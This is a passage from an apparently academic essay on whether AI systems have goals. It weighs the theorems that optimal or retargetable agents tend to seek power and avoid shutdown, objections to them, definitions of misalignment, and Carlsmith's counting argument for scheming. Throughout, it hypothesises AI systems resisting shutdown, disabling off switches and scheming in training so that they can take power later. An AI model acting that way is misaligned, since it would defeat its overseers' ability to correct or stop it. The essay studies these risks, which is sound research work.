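Adam Shimi, a researcher who worked on defining goal-directedness, argued that only a system's behavior should determine how goal-directed it is. We care about goal-directedness because we want to predict whether a system will be safe and useful, and both depend on what it does, not how it is built. If goal-directedness depended on internal structure, he reasoned, two systems could be equally safe and useful but differ in how goal-directed they were, and the concept would be a poor guide to safety and usefulness.

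One critic replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if safety depends only on behavior, goal-directedness may be one of the causes of behavior, in which case it makes sense to look for it inside the system. Similarly, a bridge's safety depends only on how it would move under traffic, but engineers still inspect the steel because they can't test every possible load.

The critic also thought that goal-directedness isn't necessary for danger, since a system could make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it, as nuclear weapons can. The critic wanted a concept that would apply to people, because building AI that does what humans want requires some account of what humans want. Shimi didn't want to focus on humans first, but he accepted the other criticisms of his argument. He still favored a behavioral definition. He disagreed that we might have to think about a system's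 insides to work out which behavior matters, though he admitted he had no conclusive arguments against this view. The critic was open to a behavioral definition and objected only to Shimi's argument for it.

Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate all the behavior a system would ever produce from the behavior people have seen. Suppose two programs play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and play every ordinary game the same way. One uses the rules to search through continuations, while the other looks up each position in a table of good moves. If we change the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching program will still play well once it has the new rules, but the other will keep making moves that now lose. Shimi is therefore right that the programs differ in behavior, though the critic is also right that watching ordinary games could not have revealed the difference. Reading the code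 could have.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization illustrates both points. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a system takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over goals R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over rules d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

The first formula gives the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal R, and the second if it is following a fixed rule d that links what it sees to what it does. In both, η is the weight given to each possibility in advance. The system counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger. In tests on simulated paths in a grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position received a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorized a route and moved at random elsewhere received 0.07.

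The test uses only behavior, and it separates the competent failure from the incompetent one. But it relies on paths from the new environment, after the failure has happened. Someone must also list the possible goals and give them weights, and both the list and the weights are part of a frame.

Evidence from inside a system can also mislead, and it helps a forecast only if we know which parts control the behavior in question. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and in a typical run with the permeable wall its estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. Someone who read the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there, but it went through every time. Langosco and colleagues conclude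 that the actor and the critic had learned different goals.

### Forecasting dispositions

We can state what a risk argument predicts using dispositions instead of goals. "It would disable its off switch if someone tried to use it" tells us what we need to know without mentioning survival or any other aim. The earlier calculation of the chance of harm used only facts of this kind. Making the forecast without goals is harder, because nobody has a complete list of what a system would do in every situation, so a forecaster needs a rule for predicting new cases from observed ones. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) notes that very similar behavior in AI training can lead to radically different outcomes later, depending on the motivation behind it. A goal reductionist can read "motivation" as whatever makes the behavior continue in one way rather than another.

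One possible rule relies on a system's training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using every pair of 24 objects. They gave each object a score s and modeled the choices like this:

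probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. When the scores were fitted to some of the pairs, the formula correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent. They also remained attracted to features of the first object after training on the second. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history alone.

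This is good evidence that a goal-like description can support forecasts beyond training, at least for simple agents. But a rule learned from one kind of agent may not work for another. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to an object's shape than its color, whereas color mattered more in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. There, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

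Even certainty about the goal may not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a system always chooses what it believes will best achieve a known goal, and that its beliefs about the effects of its choices are correct in the environment where people have observed it. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and aims for the most good outcomes. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that controls their blood pressure. They construct two sets of beliefs that the system might have, and working through their example gives these expected rates of good outcomes:

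| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer who has seen only the original patients can't tell which set of beliefs the system has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose even if they know its goal. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observations are enough to rule out at least one choice in the new situation. Roughly, this is more likely if the new condition was already common in the original environment. The result is discouraging for risk arguments because a real opportunity to take power would be unlike anything previously observed. It affects goal realists as much as reductionists, because even an observer who has correctly identified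 a real goal needs to know the system's beliefs to predict its actions.

A forecaster can also consider several possible goals at once. Armstrong and colleagues tried something like this with CoinRun, using an algorithm owned by their company, Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 of the changed levels without reward and produced two hypotheses, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a version that aimed for the average of the two hypotheses got it in 65.42%. When a person looked at one image for each hypothesis and picked the right one, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

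If all the goals that still fit a system's behavior lead to the same action, we can forecast that action without knowing which goal is right. In CoinRun, the agent's goal could have been to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. Both goals implied that it would avoid the lava, and it did. Instrumental convergence is supposed to support forecasts of power-seeking in the same way, though that depends on which possible goals we count and how we weight them.

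## What the power-seeking theorems assume about goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. It isn't obvious what we can infer from a count of reward functions about a machine whose reward function is unknown, or that may not have one. Later theorems count things other than reward functions, and one of them doesn't require the finished system to have a goal.

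### Why keeping options open is usually optimal

Turner and colleagues use a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. In each state it picks an action, which fixes the probability of each possible next state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, with later rewards again discounted by γ.

They define the power that a state s gives an agent as:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

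V*(s) is the total reward an agent starting in s could expect if it acted optimally for the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into something like an average per step. E is the average over a range of reward functions. A state therefore gives more power if an agent starting there could do better on average across the goals it might have.

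For example, suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state it can never leave gets the same reward forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so this agent has more power.

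The definition of power doesn't mention the agent's own goal, but someone has to choose the range of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the range contains only a reward function that rewards shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. To avoid relying on one choice, they take a reward function and consider all its permutations, which are the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. They call this set its *orbit*. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations favor it as favor the other. "Most" therefore means at least half, leaving ties aside. They note that this gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice.

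The proof relies on swapping rewards. Suppose turning left leads to one final state, while turning right leads to a choice of two. If a reward function makes left best, swapping the reward of the state on the left with that of a state on the right makes right best. This swap pairs each permutation of the rewards that favors left with its own permutation that favors right, so at least as many permutations favor right as favor left.

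Turner and colleagues show that agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time tend not to end up in any one state if they could settle in others instead. Such an agent may still pass through that state, as a robot may pass through the middle of a room without stopping there forever. Shutdown is different because the agent can't pass through it on the way to somewhere else, so it will tend to avoid shutdown entirely.

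The theorem is not true by definition, because gaining power can be a detour from an agent's goal. Turner and colleagues give an example with random rewards where one route has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but the more powerful route is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, because learned policies are rarely optimal and designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) draws the stronger conclusion that since most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". This treats a proportion of reward functions as a probability, which requires some reason to think that training is about as likely to produce one permutation of a reward function as another.

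### Choosing without maximizing

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. In place of a reward function they use a parameter θ, which can be any setting that affects what a decision procedure chooses. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when the setting is θ. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that:

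whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

Here φθ is the setting θ with its entries rearranged. A single rearrangement φ turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B.

Suppose n rearrangements each turn every setting that favors A into one that favors B, and they never produce the same setting twice. Then each setting that favors A yields n different settings that favor B, and no two settings that favor A yield the same one. So at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A.

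Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orderings, and several different procedures could use them to pick an outcome:

| Procedure | Orderings that favor survival | Ties | Orderings that favor death | Average chance of survival |
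|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Pick the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Pick at random, with much better odds for higher utilities | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| Pick at random and ignore utility | 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Always pick death | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% |

The first five rows have the same average because their procedures treat death the same as a fruit with equal utility, and two of the three outcomes are fruits. The last procedure is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a procedure that uses a dial numbered from 1 to 6 instead of utilities. Pac-Man dies if the dial is at 1 and survives at the other five settings.

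Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't tell from behavior alone whether a system is pursuing an outcome well or pursuing its opposite badly. That doubt about goals makes no difference in the first two rows, because survival wins by 4 to 2 in both.

The procedures still have to be competent. The one that ignores utility picks a final outcome at random and then reliably gets there, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to driving to a random destination instead of turning the steering wheel at random. It has no stable ranking of outcomes, but in Soares's behaviorist sense it would want whichever outcome it had picked.

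Turner and Tadepalli explicitly attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the trained policy. Engineers choose a setting, such as a reward function, and training turns it into a policy that acts. The theorem compares settings. Nothing in the finished policy has to correspond to the setting, just as nothing in the thermostat calculates its reward. The finished policy doesn't have to be retargetable either, since a process that could have produced very different systems may still produce one that nobody can redirect after training. If we already know a system's policy, the theorem adds nothing, because the policy determines whether the system will avoid shutdown.

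"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Montezuma's Revenge to explain why better training methods may be more retargetable. Suppose the player earns different rewards for a key in the first room and a sword several rooms away. If the key is worth more, a trained agent may stay in the first room. Swapping the two rewards should produce an agent that leaves to get the sword, but only if the training method explores far enough to find it. DQN, an older algorithm, can't train agents to leave the first room, whatever the rewards are. A newer one, Go-Explore, can explore much more of the game.

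Turner and Tadepalli then speculate that highly capable agents may pursue goals represented inside them, and that different rewards in training would produce different internal goals. They use this speculation to explain why future training processes might be retargetable toward outcomes that require power in the real world, but their theorem doesn't depend on it.

### Counting outcomes in Pac-Man

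The 4 to 2 result depends on treating the cherry and the apple as separate outcomes. We could call them both "fruit", or we could distinguish five ways for Pac-Man to die. Assuming that he picks the outcome with the highest utility and that no two outcomes have the same utility, the count changes as follows:

| Outcomes | Share of orderings in which survival is best |
|---|---|
| Death, cherry, apple | 4 of 6, or 67% |
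| Death, fruit | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Five kinds of death, cherry, apple | 2 in 7, or 29% |

If an observer could pick any of these lists, the theorem would support any conclusion the observer liked. We therefore need a basis other than the observer's choice for deciding which outcomes to count separately.

One candidate is what the system can control. The figure of 2 in 7 assumes that Pac-Man can choose how to die. If the ghost always kills him the same way, he can't reach the other four kinds of death, and survival is still best in two thirds of orderings. If chance decides which of the five deaths he gets, then going left is worth the average of their utilities, m. Suppose every utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Death is better only if both fruits are worth less than m, which has probability m². The average value of m² is 4/15, so survival is best with probability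 11/15, or about 73%.

How much Pac-Man can control depends on the game, not on how anyone describes his goal. Turner and colleagues' definition of an option partly captures this, because it counts the patterns of future states that an agent can bring about, not just the states that exist. Their theorem doesn't apply when chance decides how Pac-Man dies, because neither direction's options include a copy of the other's.

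The count depends on the range of goals as well as on what Pac-Man can control. When we merge the two fruits, Pac-Man can still choose between them, but the count no longer includes goals under which one is worth more than the other. We have restricted the variables a goal can depend on, which is one of the choices in a frame. The range of goals matters even if the list of outcomes stays the same. Suppose again that chance decides among five deaths, but each possible goal now gives a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other six. For five of the seven goals, the valuable outcome is a death, so Pac-Man should go left, because a one in five chance of getting it is better than none. The share of goals that favor survival falls from 73% back to 29%.

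We could also distinguish outcomes by what the system can detect. In one version of the Montezuma's Revenge example, Turner and Tadepalli count the different screens the agent could be seeing after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if it leaves the first room, partly because it can collect more combinations of points and objects. This count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it treats screens that differ only in the score as different outcomes. It is unclear why such differences should affect our forecast.

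The best candidate is probably the training process. Engineers could list the reward settings they might use, train a system with each, and record what the resulting policies do. In another version of the example, the reward can depend only on keys, swords, torches and amulets, so differences in anything else don't add settings to the count. Someone still has to choose the list of settings, but they can base it on what developers do, without deciding what any of the trained systems wants.

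The training process also determines whether we should count actions or their results. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If changing the settings only changes the agent's first move, most settings lead to death, because four of the five moves are fatal. If it changes which distant result the agent reaches, most settings favor climbing down, because most results require the agent to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli think the first kind of retargetability is less worrying but also less useful. Experiments on a training process could show which kind it has.

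### Thorstad's objections

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem can't support the argument from power-seeking. He says the argument requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would likely pursue things such as power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. It isn't enough that these things would help with many goals (Goal Realization), or even that many agents would pursue them (Goal Pursuit). Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could use more money but doesn't hack the payroll. Similarly, Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wanting to wipe out all their competitors.

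Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was trying to take over, but not why a system would try. Turner and colleagues define power as being in a good position to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want that in order to save whales. The objection succeeds against any argument that infers a takeover directly from the theorem. Turner and colleagues themselves only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

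*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a different reason to expect power-seeking. A system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals behind this behavior. This argument relies on a causal process rather than a count of goals. It also assumes much more about the individual system, which must have such goals and act on its beliefs about its supervisors.

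The second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states that correspond to harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland has 95 final states and the outside world has 5, the best state is in Dreamland for 95% of permutations. The reasoning that led Turner and colleagues to expect agents to avoid shutdown then implies that most agents should enter Dreamland and stay there.

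Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad choices. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, engineers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, they have given up counting states and can no longer argue that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

One reply to the first option is that developers wouldn't accept Dreamland. A system that spends its time counting sheep does no useful work, so they would keep training it until it stayed outside. The second option is more promising. Few of the settings that engineers might really use would reward one way of counting sheep over another, so Dreamland adds very little if we count only those settings. This gives us a reason to treat its states alike that doesn't depend on what suits the argument. But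 we then have to count only realistic settings for the outside world too. It is no longer obvious that most of those favor avoiding shutdown, so the size of the danger becomes a question for experiments.

Thorstad's third objection, "motivational inertness", is that agents act on the values they have and not on permutations of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A permutation of these values would favor robbery, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, most permutations would favor a crime. This doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them, and that a capable, reasonably well-trained system could not easily have ended up preferring human disempowerment to its own shutdown.

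The objection is correct about any agent whose values we know. It has less force before training, when we don't know which policy will result, and against Turner and Tadepalli, whose parameters are inputs to training and not the values of a finished agent. Changing an input can change what the resulting system does, but engineers don't choose inputs at random, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they choose ones that lead to power-seeking. Thorstad's optimism needs evidence too. He reports that the language model GPT-4o, told to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to infect people with tumors to speed up research. This shows that the model could recognize the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task.

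### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that an agent has learned a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the reward function used to train it. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In CoinRun, for example, the set includes both a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

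We can't infer from an agent's behavior in training what rewards its goal assigns to states it never visited, so we can rearrange those rewards and the resulting goal will still be compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar apply this to an agent that finds itself in an unfamiliar state and must either accept shutdown or do something else. Suppose the agent could keep returning to any of n states if it avoids shutdown. For each compatible goal that favors shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of these n states, and the new goal will favor staying on. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, which is at least half if n is 1 and at least 90% if n is 9.

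The proof works because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the others repeatedly. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent in the shutdown state keeps receiving the shutdown reward forever. Krakovna and Kramar also have to assume that no reward is negative, since an agent that lost a point at every step might do best to shut down immediately.

The agent must also be patient enough. A state counts toward n only if the visits to it, discounted by γ, add up to more than 1. Suppose the agent can reach a state in ten steps and then stay there. The total is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is about 3.9 if γ is 0.9 but about 0.004 if γ is 0.5. A less patient agent therefore has fewer states that count, so the theorem gives a weaker guarantee.

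This is a good reply to part of Thorstad's third objection. He complained that Turner and colleagues don't model training, and Krakovna and Kramar show that some permutations remain compatible with even perfect behavior in training. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to pick any compatible goal. Brown and Young's experiments count against this. Their maze agents stayed attracted to features of the objects they had trained on, so their choices between unfamiliar objects were far from random. If a system has learned to accept shutdown in many familiar situations, it may well accept shutdown in a new one too.

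Krakovna and Kramar's model also excludes this kind of carryover by assuming that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. They list these simplifications and ask for further work on how likely they are to hold.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires, and that we should think of them as a random sample from all possible desires. He represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world could be. His random sample meets three conditions: we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well, our uncertainty is symmetric around that level, and learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

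Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. This is compatible with the Pac-Man result. If Sia has to choose between death, a cherry and an apple, she is as likely to prefer death to the cherry as the cherry to death, and the same is true of death and the apple. But if the three utilities have the same distribution, she will like one of the fruits best two thirds of the time, because there are two of them.

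He does find that Sia will be biased towards preserving her desires, choosing actions that allow more choices later, and choosing actions that leave less to chance. To prove the last bias, he also assumes that the utilities all follow the same bell curve. The value of an uncertain action is an average over several worlds, so it is usually close to the middle. The value of a more certain action varies more, so it is more often the highest, though also more often the lowest. In his example with three actions, the most certain one is best about 38% of the time and the least certain one about 29%.

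Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology, all of which are on Bostrom's list. He notes that a new and disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its own life. Like Thorstad, he separates the value of having something from the wisdom of pursuing it. He concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

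The bias toward preserving desires depends most on there being a definite fact about what the agent wants, as in Bostrom's version. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* rejects this bias even for agents with definite goals, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require them to preserve those goals. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

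Gallow's results depend partly on how finely he divides outcomes. He thinks that in real decisions, outcomes include how they came about. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting its work to take over the world, even if it could calculate more digits afterward. Calculating a million digits after a takeover is then a different outcome from calculating a million digits without one. If we count outcomes this way, gaining power removes options as well as adding them, because it rules out every outcome in which the agent didn't gain power.

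Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and that we know almost nothing about its utility function. Each outcome is as likely as any other to have a given utility. He rules out no utility function in advance except those that value all outcomes equally, because a system with such a function would in effect have no final goals. An agent has more power if it can bring about a larger set of *lotteries*, meaning assignments of probabilities to outcomes.

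If one situation offers every option that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first also lets the agent improve on every lottery available in the second, whichever outcomes the agent prefers, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney uses these results to defend the idea that survival is a convergent goal, since an agent that survives could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

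Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and in many of these cases neither option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict which one a random agent will probably choose. His proof uses a choice like this one, here with ten outcomes:

| Goal | Rule out any one outcome, with equal chances for the rest | Triple the chance of any one outcome relative to each of the others |
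|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The figures are the highest expected utilities the agent can get. An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the worst outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the best one. We need to know which kind of agent is more common to predict the choice. The prediction for Pac-Man also depended on this when chance decided how he would die.

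The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind could do better than having it, whatever its utility function. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. Tarsney's results predict much less in a world where many others also have power.

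Even then, seeking power doesn't have to mean taking it from people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings, but not at the others' expense. Like Gallow, he notes that outcomes could be so fine-grained that absolute power is impossible, and an agent might dislike seeking power. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider it just as likely to like power as to dislike it.

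### Which results need a goal

These five results make different assumptions about the individual system:

| Result | Assumption about the system | What the result counts or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | It acts optimally for some reward function | Permutations of reward functions |
| Turner and Tadepalli | It comes from a retargetable process | Parameter settings |
| Krakovna and Kramar | It has learned a goal that fits its behavior in training | Goals compatible with training |
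| Gallow | It chooses rationally by its desires | Possible desires |
| Tarsney | It maximizes expected utility and doesn't value all outcomes equally | Possible utility functions |

Only Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't assume that the individual system has a goal. The other four assume that the system's choices follow from a definite ranking of outcomes. A goal reductionist could still accept them by reading "has this goal" as "behaves as if it were maximizing this function". That reading would be enough for the mathematics unless every policy is optimal for the function, as with the zero reward function.

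On this reading, however, two goal ascriptions that fit everything a system would ever do describe the same policy, so counting goals can give a different result from counting policies. The Pac-Man example has six orderings of utilities but only three policies, because an agent that ranks death first goes left whichever fruit it ranks second. Each policy has two orderings, so survival gets two thirds whether we count orderings or policies. When chance decides how Pac-Man dies, two of the three policies still lead to survival, but the share of goals that favor survival was 73% with one range of goals and 29% with another. None of these figures is the probability that a trained system will survive, which depends on how often training produces each policy.

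Like the chance of harm in the off-switch example, that frequency doesn't depend on anyone's account of the systems' goals. If engineers train 1,000 systems with a representative range of settings, and 600 of them avoid shutdown in a test, everyone should expect about 60% of new systems from the same process to avoid shutdown in that test. People who ascribe different goals to the systems may still predict different results in a different test.

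The figure of 600 does not follow from the theorems. They weight permutations equally, or make similar assumptions of ignorance, because they contain no information about how developers choose settings or how learning generalizes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power-seeking as proven or measured only for optimal policies, for learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and for small simulated environments. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss, and cites Turner's own warning that trained policies do not necessarily optimize reward.

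## Misalignment and scheming without a definite goal

The power-seeking theorems don't establish how often training produces systems that would resist people. People who argue that it often will usually call the dangerous systems *misaligned*. The most worrying misaligned systems would be *schemers*, which behave well in training or testing so that they can pursue a different goal later. Calling a system misaligned seems to compare its real goal with the one people wanted it to have, and calling it a schemer seems to compare its real goal with the one it displays. If no single fact settles what a system's goal is, it isn't obvious that either comparison makes sense.

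### What the definitions of misalignment require

Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whom Thorstad quotes, call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". Carlsmith instead calls unintended behavior misaligned if it is caused by problems with a system's objectives. In case nobody can find a good way to trace behavior to objectives, he mentions a broader fallback definition that would cover any harmful effect of a system, whatever its cause.

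We can compare the definitions using the thermostat with a candle next to its sensor. The designers wanted the room at 20 degrees, but it goes cold, and the two observers disagree about whether the thermostat aims at the room temperature or the sensor reading.

| Definition of misalignment | If it aims at the room temperature | If it aims at the sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable goals | Aligned | Misaligned |
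| Unintended behavior caused by objectives | Incompetent but not misaligned | Misaligned |
| Harmful effects, whatever the cause | Misaligned | Misaligned |

The answer is the same in both columns only for the broadest definition. Carlsmith's definition is about behavior, but applying it still requires a fact about the goal, because the same cold room counts as misalignment on one description and incompetence on the other. He notices a related problem with his example of the share-trading system that misjudges a price. Given its false belief, we would rather it had been trying to lose money, so in one sense it was trying to do the wrong thing.

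The broadest definition also has a drawback. Carlsmith thinks "catastrophic" would cover too much, since a nuclear plant can melt down without anything seeking power, and too little, since an early attempt to gain power may do no great harm by itself. Anca Dragan's talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* likewise separates accidents, where a system causes a bad outcome but "not on purpose", from what Dragan calls optimized misalignment. Someone who doubts that machines have purposes will want to know how the two differ.

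*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests an answer. Suppose a system predicts the results of possible plans and picks the plan that a learned reward model scores highest. Better predictions should make the system safer if it does harm because its predictions are poor, but they could make it more dangerous if the reward model gives the wrong outcomes high scores, because it would plan for those outcomes more competently. We can therefore ask whether a particular improvement would make a system's behavior better or worse for people, and the answer doesn't depend on who describes the system, though it may depend on which improvement engineers choose. For example, if engineers gave the thermostat a sensor that a candle couldn't fool, the room would warm up, and both observers would agree that it would.

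For a similar reason, Carlsmith rejects a popular test of alignment, whether we would be happy for a system to pursue its objectives with unlimited power. He doubts there is one correct answer to what an omnipotent version of a company, or of his mother's dog, would do. He suggests asking instead what would follow from a particular process for improving the system. His own standard applies to the system as it is. A system is "fully aligned" if it wouldn't engage in misaligned behavior in any situation that physics allows, and "practically aligned" if it won't do so in the situations it will actually meet. Both definitions describe dispositions, but which behavior counts as "misaligned" still depends on objectives. For example, if one paperclip maximizer builds another, the second is fully aligned with the first even in situations where its efforts to make paperclips would kill its maker.

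Risk arguments also need a claim about how misaligned a system is. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal but would hardly threaten anyone. He describes two more serious possibilities. In *catastrophic underweighting*, a system gives far too little weight to some ways in which people could lose power. In *rapid swamping*, a system values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh people's loss of power. For instance, if a system valued each paperclip at 1 and human disempowerment at −1,000, 1,001 paperclips would be enough. These numbers assume a very definite goal, but the part that matters to people is the system's disposition to disempower them in exchange for the paperclips.

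### The counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model would be a schemer if developers trained it by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He assumes that the model has goals and understands that it is in training. To scheme, the model must also care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it, and expect that performing well now will later bring power to itself or to other AI systems.

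Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could earn a high reward:

| Model | What it wants | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins | They are what it wants. |
| Misgeneralized model | Round gold things | All the round gold things in training are coins. |
| Reward seeker | Reward during the current task | Coins bring reward. |
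| Schemer | Paperclips, or almost anything else, in the long term | It expects good performance to lead to power. |

Misgeneralized models, reward seekers and training saints all need fairly specific goals to perform well in training. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as scheming is a good way to achieve it. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore perform well. According to the *strict counting argument*, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

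Carlsmith doubts this argument because training doesn't pick goals at random. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but factories still make cars. He imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, and that each step of training can cut the possibilities in half. A hundred steps would then be enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. Training may also favor or disfavor schemers as a class, which would make counting goals a poor way to predict the result. Similarly, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, counting restaurants is a poor way to guess where he ate.

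He gives more weight to what he calls the *hazy counting argument*: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still perform well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have good reason to think training will avoid it. He admits this is informal and unprincipled but still finds it persuasive.

Because so many goals lead to scheming, the schemer also faces a problem, a point Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. Once a model is scheming, it behaves the same way in training whether it wants paperclips or staples, so training doesn't keep it wanting one rather than the other, and its goal may drift. But in the most common story about scheming, a model performs well to stop training from changing its goal. If its goal will drift anyway, it has less reason to scheme. A goal reductionist can accept this point by reading "its goal drifts" as "there is a change in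 what it would do with power".

### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions of the argument and put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. Their main objection is that the same reasoning falsely predicts that networks will *overfit*, meaning that they will do well on their training data but badly on new examples. A network has to learn something fairly specific to do well on new examples, while one that overfits can do almost anything with them, so there are many more ways to overfit than to generalize.

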